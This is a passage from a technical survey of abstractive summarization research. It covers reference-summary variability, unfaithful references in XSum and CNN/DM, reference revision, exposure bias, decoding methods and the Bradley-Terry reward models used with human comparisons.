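Evaluations usually cover many documents, and Harman and Over found that much of the instability caused by the choice of reference disappears when scores are combined. In their study, a judge who had written neither reference assessed, unit by unit, how much of each reference's content a system's summary conveyed. Within a document set, switching to the other reference changed the score by almost half of the higher value. But rankings of the 12 systems by median score were broadly similar across the two groups of references, with a correlation of 0.64. In the 2003 round, with 30 document sets and four references for each, the correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.90. Harman and Over concluded that the rankings were fairly stable on average, but that scores on individual document sets were not reliable.

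A later evaluation by the same institute, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, supports them. In *Evaluation of automatic summaries*, Owczarzak and Dang (2009) used 48 topics with four references each. They calculated the systems' pyramid scores from one randomly chosen reference per topic, then again from a different one, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.98. The number of topics mattered far more. With all four references, scores on one topic correlated at 0.33 with scores on another, while scores on two groups of 24 topics correlated at 0.85.

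The arithmetic behind this also shows where it stops working. Suppose that using a real reference in place of an ideal one shifts a system's score on document i by

b + rᵢ

where b is the same for every document, and rᵢ varies from one reference to the next and averages zero. Over n documents the b's average to b. If the rᵢ are independent with a typical size of σ, their average has a typical size of only σ/√n. With σ = 10 points and b = 3 points:

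| Documents | Typical random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 3 |

A random error of one point can easily reverse the order of two systems that differ by half a point, but not of two that differ by five. This may explain why ROUGE rankings are so unstable on *SummEval*, which has 100 articles and many similar systems. On the 489 documents of DUC2004, ROUGE-1 rankings from different single references had a correlation of 0.99, but there were only four systems to rank. Casola and colleagues suspect that these rankings were stable because the summaries are very short.

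The choice between two equally good facts, or between general statements and a list of aircraft, is mostly random variation. Another writer would have chosen differently, and over many documents the choices balance out. Systematic flaws do not balance out, because the references share them. Kang and Hashimoto found that a third of the headlines in Gigaword add facts that their articles lack. Collecting more headlines of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of that proportion but would not reduce it.

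The Fortuyn summaries contain both kinds of error. Van Halteren and Teufel wrote a consensus summary from the 45 facts that at least 30% of the writers had included. This excluded the false claim about an arrest at the scene, which too few writers had made. The BBC article quoted a correspondent's opinion that the media park where the murder took place would have been hard to enter. Every writer who used this opinion presented it as fact, so the consensus summary describes the park as well secured without attributing the view to anyone. The pyramid method can also preserve errors that many writers share, because it weights a claim by how many writers included it, not by whether the source supports it.

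Whether a writer's habit counts as random or systematic depends on who wrote the references. If one person writes all of them, that person's taste affects every document and never averages out. Van Halteren and Teufel quote a related point from the paper that introduced BLEU, a word-overlap score for translation, that a large test set with one reference per text can work if the references don't all come from the same translator. *Looking for a Few Good Metrics* (Lin, 2004) defends the DUC practice of rotating writers across topics for the same reason. The large datasets are well protected against personal quirks because thousands of journalists and Reddit users wrote them, but not against conventions that all those writers followed, such as writing highlights for people who have already read the headline.

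A flaw shared by the references leaves the ranking of systems unchanged if it lowers every system's score by the same amount. It distorts the ranking when some systems reproduce the flaw and score higher for it, as a headline generator might by learning to add a day of the week. The ranking can then be wrong even if it stays the same from one reference to another.

### What several references per document add

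Extra references help most when the score of an individual summary matters. They show which facts many writers considered important, and they allow more than one good selection of facts to score well. Teufel and van Halteren point out that averaging over more documents ranks systems reliably but doesn't show a developer which vital facts a particular summary left out.

The benefit of extra references is smaller and less certain when the goal is to rank systems. Lin found that going from one reference to three raised the correlation between ROUGE-1 and human coverage scores from 0.76 to 0.80 on a task with 149 documents. Extra references brought no improvement on a task with 624 documents, and Lin concluded that the number of documents mattered most. Translation research is somewhat more favorable to extra references. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*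 (2024) cites an earlier finding that 100 to 200 sentences with six or seven references each, at most 1,400 human translations, can be about as informative as 3,000 sentences with one. The paper also advises against using low-quality references.

More references do not reliably bring automatic scores closer to human judgment. Casola and colleagues found that they improved the correlation for older systems on *SummEval*, but had no effect or slightly reduced it for language models on GUMSum. *SQuALITY* (2022), which introduced a dataset of long documents with several summaries each, found that using multiple references made no substantial difference. Although the references were diverse, a system's summary received similar scores against all of them, so taking the best match added little. Using several references can correct for the chance selection of a single one, but word overlap remains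 insensitive to false statements and muddled paragraphs.

The translation and image-caption experiments suggested that extra references help training mainly where documents are scarce. Variation between writers can still cause problems if the network is too limited to represent it. Given the two accounts of the air crashes, such a model might produce a summary between them that neither writer would have accepted. Harman and Over ended their paper with a call for research on how variable training data affects systems that learn from it.

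But if the writers' choices differ but are equally good, a model that has learned their habits well will write summaries as good as theirs, so variation alone does not explain why readers would prefer other summaries. The model's summaries fall short when the references share faults or when readers want something better than the typical reference, and adding references from the same kind of writer fixes neither problem.

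## Reference summaries that are themselves unfaithful or incoherent

Most references in XSum, the BBC dataset, contain something that the paired article does not support. Many references in CNN/DM were originally separate bullet points and still read that way. Likelihood training teaches a model to assign probability to whatever people write, so the model's own summaries can have the same faults. Researchers have repaired references in several ways, and the results show how much of the problem comes from the references.

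### Unsupported content in XSum

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from XSum's test set and compared the reference summary for each with summaries by four models. Three trained annotators marked every passage that the article did not support and labelled it intrinsic (misrepresenting the article) or extrinsic (adding to it). The table counts a summary only if all three annotators marked at least one word in common.

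| Summaries | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Recurrent network that can copy words from the article | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| Pretrained transformer | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |

The models added outside material nearly as often as the journalists did, as we would expect if they were imitating the references. But they misrepresented the article (an intrinsic error) more than twice as often as the journalists, so the references can't explain most of those errors. Some of the journalists' intrinsic errors were also harmless. For example, a writer might use "President Obama" in the summary of an article that mentions both Obama and the presidency without connecting them.

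Maynez and colleagues assumed that the journalists' additions were true, but had annotators look up the models' unsupported claims on Wikipedia and Google. The paper reports that over 90% of the unsupported content from the pretrained model, the best of the four, was false, although its percentages work out to about 89%. A summary counted as true only if all three annotators agreed that it was.

### What a model learns from a true addition

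The journalist who dated the London mayoral election to 2016 knew the year, but the article about Zac Goldsmith's nomination never gives it. Training on this pair works like training on the Gigaword headline that added "Thursday". The model can learn that BBC opening sentences often include an election's year, and it will then supply years for other elections even when it has no way of knowing them.

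Models sometimes fill the gap through background knowledge or luck. A fifth model, which Maynez and colleagues left out of the human evaluation because of its low ROUGE scores, also produced "2016" for this article, but in the same sentence it misnamed the candidate as Zac Goldwin and had him seeking the Labour nomination. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) gives an example in which the guess was wrong. A summary dated Ban Ki-moon's election to a second term as UN Secretary-General to 2007, a year that did not appear in the source. Ban won his second term in 2011, and his first began in 2007.

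When stronger pretrained models add details that the article doesn't support, those details are more often true. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) checked 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 summaries that BART generated from XSum articles. The articles supported 67.7% of them. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, and 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. These results are much better than those of the 2020 models, partly because Cao and colleagues judged each detail separately, whereas the earlier study counted a whole summary as false if it contained one false detail.

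In one example, the article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and the summary correctly added his first name and his position as President of the European Commission. Both papers argue that true additions like this can improve a summary. But only about half of BART's additions were true, and a reader would have to look each one up to know whether it was.

### How readers rated the references

Zhang and colleagues compared the references with summaries by much larger models. Three crowd workers rated each summary for 100 articles from each news dataset. The table gives some of the averages. Faithfulness is the share of "yes" answers, and the other two qualities are scored out of 5.

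| Summaries | CNN/DM: faithful | Coherent | Relevant | XSum: faithful | Coherent | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Pegasus, fine-tuned on the references | 0.97 | 3.93 | 4.38 | 0.57 | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 0.76 | 2.65 | 3.50 | 0.80 | 2.78 | 3.52 |
| Instruct Ada, 350 million | 0.88 | 4.02 | 4.26 | 0.81 | 3.90 | 3.87 |
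| Instruct Davinci, 175 billion | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Instruct Davinci, shown five references | 0.98 | 4.13 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 4.83 | 4.33 |

XSum's single-sentence references are fairly coherent, but raters found only 37% of them faithful. CNN/DM's references are mostly faithful but disjointed. For example, one about a £140,000 handbag begins with a "rare tote" and doesn't name the maker, Hermes, until the last sentence, which is about celebrities who like the brand.

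Pegasus, a pretrained model fine-tuned on these references, scored higher than the references on every measure. Exact imitation would only have matched their scores, but Pegasus used beam search, which probably left out some of the rarer mistakes. Beam search could not stop Pegasus from adding facts, because most of XSum's writers do so too. Pegasus scored only 0.57 for faithfulness on XSum, while Instruct Davinci scored 0.97 without any example summaries in its prompt.

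These two models differ in much besides their training data, so the last two rows of the table are a better test. Zhang and colleagues added five articles with their references to Instruct Davinci's prompt, leaving the model unchanged. On XSum, its faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.77 while its coherence rose from 4.41 to 4.83. The model had picked up both the smooth style of BBC opening sentences and their reliance on facts that don't appear in the rest of the article. On CNN/DM, where the references are mostly faithful, adding examples changed little. The XSum result comes from a single set of five short articles, which the researchers picked by hand because some articles in the dataset were unreadable.

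The Instruct models are versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow written requests, a step called instruction tuning. This tuning mattered more than model size. Instruct Ada's summaries were far more coherent and relevant than those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 500 times as many parameters but often ignored the request to summarize. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the improvement may come from better summaries in the tuning data, learning from human feedback, or practice on many kinds of task, but they could not separate these effects.

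Later evidence on instruction tuning is mixed. In *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters on 2,000 articles and scored their summaries automatically by similarity to summaries from larger models. Instruction tuning raised the score of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from 64.3 to 74.4 out of 100. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 already scored 71.4 without instruction tuning and did not improve with it.

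### Better human summaries

People hired to write summaries produced much better ones than the dataset references. Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers to summarize 100 of the articles in about 50 words each, as if for a newsletter. Crowd workers gave these summaries 0.93 for faithfulness, 4.39 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance, compared with 0.98, 4.26 and 4.40 for Instruct Davinci. Part of the improvement over XSum's references came from showing the freelancers the whole article, including the opening sentence that the dataset removes.

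In a separate comparison of 100 pairs, annotators liked the freelancers' summaries and Instruct Davinci's equally well overall, but their individual preferences varied so much that agreement was barely above chance. The model copied far more from the articles than the freelancers did. One annotator who had paraphrased freely when working as a writer still preferred the model's summary 57% of the time, which suggests that how people write is an imperfect guide to what they like to read.

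In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) found that raters preferred summaries by large language models to human ones on all five kinds of material tested. Annotators also counted the sentences with unsupported content in summaries of 50 items of each kind. For single news articles, they found 13 in the human summaries and 8 in GPT-4's. For sets of several articles, they found 62 in the human summaries and 5 in GPT-4's. But Pu and colleagues gathered the human news summaries in the same way as the older datasets, from sources such as the Daily Mail's website. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about that kind of reference than about how well a person can summarize when given a clear assignment.

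The obstacle is cost. Zhang and colleagues paid $4 per summary, so replacing all 227,000 of XSum's references would cost about $900,000.

### Filtering and revising references

If the main fault lies in the data rather than in maximum likelihood training, better references should fix most of the problem. The easiest way to improve them is to delete the bad ones. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) describes an earlier filter that dropped references containing names absent from the article. The filter kept 99% of the references in CNN/DM and 66% of those in XSum. Since Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 77% of the XSum references they examined, many flawed ones must have passed this filter. Checking names also does nothing about the disjointed highlights in CNN/DM.

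The 2022 paper tried revising references instead, because it used hospital records, where filtering would discard too much. The source is the set of notes staff wrote during a patient's stay, about 7,500 tokens on average, and the reference is the account of the stay in the discharge summary. Only 60% of the diagnoses, drugs, tests and treatments in these references appear in the notes. According to one reference sentence, a patient received Robitussin and codeine for a cough. The cough appears in the notes but neither drug does, so the revised sentence keeps the cough, removes the drugs and adds the breathing support recorded in the notes.

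The researchers trained a model to make such revisions. They took sentences that the notes supported, corrupted them by deleting passages and swapping in other medical terms, and had the model restore the originals using the notes. They used this model to revise the 59% of reference sentences that the notes did not fully support. The model wrote ten candidates for each sentence, and the researchers used an automatic score to choose one. They then trained the same summarizer on each version of the references.

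| References used for training | Unsupported medical terms in the model's summaries | Supported reference terms that the summaries included |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.2% |
| Loss truncation on the originals | 36.3% | 47.4% |
| Filtered for unsupported content | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Unsupported sentences replaced by sentences from the notes | 5.4% | 52.4% |
| Revised, staying close to the notes | 3.8% | 54.0% |
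| Revised, with more paraphrasing | 5.6% | 57.1% |

Filtering halved the rate of unsupported terms but slightly reduced coverage. Revision lowered the rate and increased coverage. These figures may overstate the benefit of revision, because the term-matching program that produced them also helped decide which sentences to revise. A clinician's ratings of ten cases, on a scale of 1 to 5, support the main finding. Accuracy scored 1.5 for training on the original references, 3.2 for filtering and 3.5 for revision with more paraphrasing. But coherence fell from 3.5 with the originals to 2.7 with revision, probably because the reviser worked on one sentence at a time and could not take account of how each fitted into the whole. Ten cases and one rater are too few to estimate the size of either change reliably.

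### References written by stronger models

A strong language model can write new references for far less than a freelancer would charge. In *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2023) kept BART and the likelihood loss and changed only the references for CNN/DM articles. They trained BART on about 10,000 summaries by GPT-3.5 and a smaller number by GPT-4, then compared its summaries of 50 articles with GPT-3.5's. BART matched or beat GPT-3.5 on 2 of the 50 articles when trained on the original highlights and on 18 when trained on the new references. A version trained on 280,000 summaries by Llama 2 also reached 18.

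This is the most direct evidence that poor references hold likelihood training back, but it has limits. The new references made BART's summaries about 16% longer, the same length as GPT-3.5's, and raters often favour longer summaries. The researchers agreed on the winner only 55% of the time. They did not rate faithfulness, because they saw few factual errors on CNN/DM and would have needed a much larger sample to compare them. OpenAI and Meta had already trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on human feedback, so these models' summaries pass on some of its benefits.

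Contrastive learning produced a further gain from the same references that likelihood training had not. In this method, the network receives several summaries of an article, ranked from best to worst, and learns to give the better ones higher probability. Liu and colleagues ranked the summaries by how closely their content matched the Llama 2 summary. BART then matched or beat GPT-3.5 on 25 of the 50 articles, up from 18.

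New references also change how well automatic scores work. With XSum's own references, ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of −0.27 with faithfulness across the systems that Zhang and colleagues tested, so systems whose summaries were closer to the references tended to be less faithful. With the freelancers' summaries as references, the correlation became positive. Xu and colleagues tried references written by a large Qwen model, which raised ROUGE-L's correlation with human relevance ratings on XSum from 0.26 to 0.71 but lowered its correlation with coherence ratings from 0.68 to 0.50. Xu and colleagues also warn that a system can score higher than it should by making the same mistakes as the model that wrote the references.

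### Errors that remain with clean references

Models that write far better summaries than XSum's references still make factual errors. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes unsupported content as a continuing problem for models of the GPT-4o and Llama 3 generation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that, under broad conditions, a model trained to match error-free text will still generate errors, so cleaning the data would not be enough.

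Their proof compares writing answers with judging them. Suppose each prompt has some valid answers and some plausible errors. Build a test in which half the examples are valid answers from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if an answer counts as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the smallest number of errors for any prompt. Then

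error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (share of the test judged wrongly) − V/E − δ

V is the largest number of valid answers for any prompt. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to answers above the threshold and those answers' share of the training distribution. Likelihood training tends to make δ small, because if it were large, rescaling those probabilities would reduce the loss.

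A prompt that asks for a person's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. If the model misjudges 20% of the test and δ is 0.01, its error rate is at least 0.40 − 0.005 − 0.01, or about 38%. A model that can't tell the right date from the others has to spread its probability over many dates, nearly all of them wrong. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training data.

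Kalai and colleagues accept that a model that exactly matched error-free writers would make no errors, but note that training one would take a prohibitive amount of data. They treat flawed training text as a separate cause that adds to the errors they derive.

Summarizing differs from recalling someone's birthday because the document usually contains the facts the model needs. Arbitrary facts become a problem when reference summaries add them from outside the document, as with the 2016 election. That reference is true, so it would pass a check for false statements, but a model trained on it still learns to guess. The model could leave the year out, which is equivalent to saying "I don't know", but the loss penalizes that omission whenever the reference includes the year.

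Models also make errors when they handle their input badly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, counted correctly. The intrinsic errors on XSum look like failures of this kind, since the models made them far more often than the journalists did. Pretraining reduced them only slightly in the XSum study.

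The theorem does not predict how often a summarizer will err. It covers answers sampled at random from the model, but many summarizers pick the most probable words, and the bound is low when a model can easily recognize errors. Kalai and colleagues also say that errors are inevitable only for base models, which are trained purely to match text, because later training can teach a model to withhold an answer when it is unsure.

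In the hospital experiment, the researchers replaced every unsupported reference sentence with one from the notes. The references then contained no medical terms that their program counted as unsupported, but the model trained on them still produced such terms at a rate of 5.4%, down from 36.8% with the original references.

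## Training on human text, then generating alone

Models trained on clean references still make some errors. One possible cause is that a model learns to continue text written by people but must then continue its own. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, call this mismatch exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to human-written prefixes (the words before the one it has to predict). They argue that this mismatch makes errors accumulate. The rule for choosing words from the model's probabilities can also cause problems.

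### How one error can lead to another

Suppose a model summarizing the article about Zac Goldsmith's nomination begins with "Nigel". It learned in training to continue from the correct name, but now it must continue from a wrong one. In British political news of the time, "Nigel" usually meant Nigel Farage, the leader of UKIP, so the model becomes more likely to go on to give the candidate's party as UKIP. One of the summaries that Maynez and colleagues collected contained both errors, although that doesn't prove that one caused the other.

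The standard mathematical account comes from imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert's decisions, for example in steering a car in a video game. In text generation, the expert is the human writer and each decision is the next word. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the program's errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose that the program makes the wrong choice with average probability ε in situations the expert reaches, and that each of the T steps costs between 0 and 1. Then

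program's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

The program can make its first mistake at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε at each. In the worst case, that mistake leads to a situation unlike anything in training, and the program gets every remaining step wrong, making up to T mistakes in total.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a formula for a known example in which errors grow this way. In the example, a program predicts a string of 0s and 1s from its own previous output, so one mistake makes every later symbol wrong until another mistake reverses it. The table applies the formula to an error rate of 1%.

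| Length (T) | Expected errors if every prefix is correct (Tε) | Expected errors in the example | Upper limit (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 16 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 20.4 | 64 |

A mistake in a summary does less harm than this, since a model that writes "Nigel" can still get the date of the election right. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost over T steps is at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the program itself reaches and u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When u is small, errors grow only in proportion to length. In their training method, the program acts, the expert says what to do in each situation it reaches, and the program is retrained on those answers. To train a summarizer this way, a person would have to supply the best next word for a huge number of half-finished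 drafts.

Later theory also weakens the case against maximum likelihood. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that, when the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, training with the log loss gives a guarantee that does not worsen as sequences get longer. The squared distance between the program's distribution over whole sequences and the expert's is at most 2 ln(M/δ)/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, M is the number of candidate models and δ is the allowed failure probability. Summary writers are much less consistent than this, so the theorem does not settle whether maximum likelihood is adequate for summarization.

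### Training on the model's own words

Ranzato and colleagues tried to fix exposure bias with a method called MIXER. The network first learns from reference headlines with the ordinary loss. It then writes the last two or three words of each headline itself, and a reward based on the headline's ROUGE-2 score raises or lowers the probability of those words. The part the network writes gradually grows until it covers the whole headline.

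On Gigaword headlines, MIXER raised ROUGE-2 from 13.01 with ordinary training to 16.22. However, ROUGE-2 was both the reward and the test metric, and the study had no human ratings. The study also tested a method that addressed exposure bias by feeding the network some of its own words during training, but kept the ordinary loss. This method scored 12.18 on headlines, slightly worse than ordinary training, which suggests that MIXER's gain there came mainly from rewarding the test metric. But in translation, the same method achieved most of MIXER's gain, raising BLEU from 17.74 to 20.12, compared with 20.73 for MIXER.

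The simpler method has a flaw that may have hurt its results. It always trains the model to produce the next word of the reference, whatever the model has already written. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the method trains the model to write "walk" again.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, found stronger evidence of harm when a model is given unfamiliar material. They trained German-to-English systems on medical text and tested them on medical text and four other kinds, including subtitles and the Koran. Annotators judged 1 to 2% of the translations of medical text, and 33 to 35% of the others, to be at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. One system translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it", which resembles the instructions in a medicine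 leaflet.

Wang and Sennrich then trained the systems further on their own translations, with a loss that favoured those closer to the reference. This reduced the unrelated translations from 35% to 29% in one system and from 33% to 26% in another. To see why, they compared the probabilities that the original model gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar text, the model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable, so a translation that began wrongly could continue that way with little loss of probability. After the further training, the model gave the correct words a higher probability later in the sentence too. But most of the unrelated translations remained, and the new loss changed the objective as well as the prefixes, so exposure bias accounts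 for only part of the problem.

### How well models recover

If exposure bias is serious, a model should write much better after human text than after its own. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, using a language model trained on Wikipedia articles. They gave the model the start of an article, followed by 20 to 60 words from either the real article or the model's own output, and had it write 20 more. Crowd workers rated these continuations from 0 to 5.

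| Length of prefix | Quality after human text | Quality after model text | Consistency after human text | Consistency after model text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 3.74 | 3.72 | 3.43 | 3.31 |
| 40 words | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 3.63 |
| 60 words | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.93 | 3.80 |

The model's own prefixes lowered quality by about 1% and consistency with the context by about 3%, and neither drop grew with length. Shuffling the words of a human prefix had a larger effect, lowering an automatic quality score by 6 to 9%, but the model recovered as it wrote further. He and colleagues also point out that the likelihood loss already compares whole texts, through the forward KL divergence. A model that matched human writers exactly would produce prefixes like theirs, and exposure bias would disappear. They acknowledge that a model that ignored all earlier words would pass their tests easily while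 writing nonsense.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion with much longer texts. They had a small GPT-2 model continue Wikipedia passages up to 512 tokens, and used a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia as a stand-in for human writers. They measured how far the two models' predictions differed after human text and after the small model's own text. The accumulated difference grew almost with the square of the length. Generating alone added 39% to the total difference when the model sampled at random, 61% when it always took the most probable word, and 70% with beam search.

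Differences in text length and evaluation method may help reconcile these results. The excess error Arora and colleagues found grew roughly in proportion to length, so it should be much smaller over the 20 to 50 words of a typical short summary. Their stand-in may also be unreliable on the repetitive text the small model often produced. The experiments by He and colleagues used texts closer in length to summaries and included human ratings.

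A language model can only add words, so it can't undo a mistake the way a program steering a car can return to the middle of the road. Ratings of later text don't capture this limit on recovery. Swamy and colleagues remark that the usual argument for learning by interaction, that it teaches recovery from mistakes, does not seem to apply unless a model can backtrack. The theory of declining quality in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) similarly assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. After writing "Nigel", a summarizer can avoid adding a false claim about UKIP, but the wrong name stays in the summary. Training the summarizer on its own output can still help by making "Nigel" less probable.

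### Choosing words from the probabilities

Even without exposure bias, a poor rule for choosing words can spoil a summary. Random sampling occasionally picks very unlikely words. If the thousands of unsuitable words in the vocabulary share 2% of the probability at each step, a 40-word summary has a 55% chance of containing at least one of them. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that GPT-2 assigns this "unreliable tail" of words too much probability in total. In one example, text sampled freely from the model drifted from a story about unicorns in the Andes into an incoherent passage about TV reporters.

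Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, then samples from that set. Suppose the model predicts the next word after "Storm closes two coastal" and gives 0.80 to "schools", 0.12 to "roads", 0.05 to "ports" and 0.03 to everything else. With a threshold of 0.9, only "schools" and "roads" remain, and their probabilities become 0.87 and 0.13. The set grows when many words are plausible and shrinks when few are. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues later proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) that discarding words below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining word has nonzero probability under the true distribution.

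Searching for the most probable text causes different failures. With beam search, GPT-2 continued the unicorn story by repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. They note that repetition is less of a problem in tasks such as summarization, where the source limits what the output can contain.

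A more thorough search can make the output too short. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) developed a search that always finds a translation model's most probable output, and applied it to 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8% of them, the most probable German translation was empty. Beam search with ten candidates never returned an empty translation and scored 30.3 on BLEU, while exact search scored 2.1. Beam search avoided the empty translations because it failed to find the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences.

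Each added word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1. A 20-word translation whose words each have a probability of 0.7 has a total probability of about 0.0008. If the model gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping immediately, the empty translation is more probable than the 20-word one, even though non-empty translations together have a probability of 99.9%. As with the storm summaries earlier, the probability of a good answer is split among many wordings, so the most probable output can be both rare and useless.

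Simple corrections to the search do not fully solve this. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, the search often chose translations just above that minimum. Dividing each translation's log probability by its length corrected the lengths, but exact search still scored slightly lower than ordinary beam search (36.4 versus 37.0 on a subset of the sentences).

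### Newer models

The systems in these studies are now old, and the leading language models have since trained partly on their own outputs through reinforcement learning. A model's earlier errors can still affect its later answers. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, and had them keep a running total of the numbers as new words arrived. They replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and making models larger did not solve the problem.

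Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. Reasoning may help because it lets a model draft and correct its work before answering, which partly makes up for being unable to delete words. But keeping a running total depends on earlier answers much more than writing a summary does.

Exposure bias also remains a concern for small models trained to imitate larger ones. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reports that a small image-and-text model diverged further from the larger model when it continued its own responses, and that the gap widened as the responses grew longer. *DistillLens* (2026) uses the measure from Arora and colleagues to compare ways of training small models. Outside language, *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) found that a model generating trading messages diverged from real data 3.1 times as much at the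 end of a long run as at the start.

### How much of the summarization gap this explains

For short summaries of familiar material, exposure bias is probably a minor cause of the gap between likelihood training and human judgments. In the hospital experiment, every version of the summarizer learned from reference prefixes and then generated alone, yet training on better references removed most of the unsupported terms. Exposure bias alone can therefore have caused at most the small share that remained, although it may also have amplified the effect of the bad references. BART likewise improved greatly on CNN/DM when Liu and colleagues changed its references but kept the likelihood loss. Exposure bias could matter more for long summaries, or for a model trained on one kind of document and used on another, as in the translation study.

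Stiennon and colleagues used the same decoding method for their supervised and feedback-trained models, so decoding choices such as random sampling explain little of raters' preference for the feedback-trained model. Exposure bias could still contribute, because reinforcement learning also trained that model to continue its own summaries.

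## Turning human comparisons into a reward model

A reference shows a model one human-written summary, but not how people would judge the model's own summaries. Human comparisons provide those judgments, and a reward model trained on many thousands of them learns to give any summary a single quality score.

### What a comparison adds

Suppose a model writes two summaries of the storm report, "Storm closes two coastal schools" and "Storm closes two coastal schools on Thursday", but the report doesn't mention a day. If a rater prefers the first, training can use that comparison to penalize the invented day, which no weighting of the likelihood loss could do.

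Comparisons also cover errors that models make but human writers seldom do, such as misreading XSum articles. Raters see these errors regularly when they compare models' summaries, whereas reference summaries contain few of them, and those few are never labeled as errors.

Judging summaries usually takes raters less skill and time than writing good ones, but a single choice carries very little information. A reference gives the model a target for every word. The rater who rejected the second storm summary, however, might have objected to "Thursday" or wanted something shorter, and only many other comparisons can distinguish the two explanations.

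Asking raters which summary is best avoids the need for a fixed scale, although ratings on a scale would in principle carry more information per judgment. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first asked for scores from 1 to 10 and ran into several problems. Good raters used the scale differently from one another. When most scores were 7 or 8, a careless rater could pass the quality checks by always giving one of those. Raters also shifted their standards as the model's output changed during training.

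### From choices to scores

The usual way to convert choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each summary a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that a rater picks A is 0.73. The loss for one comparison is the negative log of the probability given to the rater's actual choice:

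loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

| Score difference | Probability that a rater picks the higher-scoring summary | Loss if the rater does | Loss if the rater picks the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Each training step raises the chosen summary's score and lowers the rejected one's, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. In the example, that probability is 0.27 if the rater picks A and 0.73 if the rater picks B.

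The loss depends only on the difference between two summaries' scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted the scores after training so that the reference summaries averaged zero. Because raters only compare summaries of the same document, the data provide no direct test of whether a score of 1 means the same thing for two different documents.

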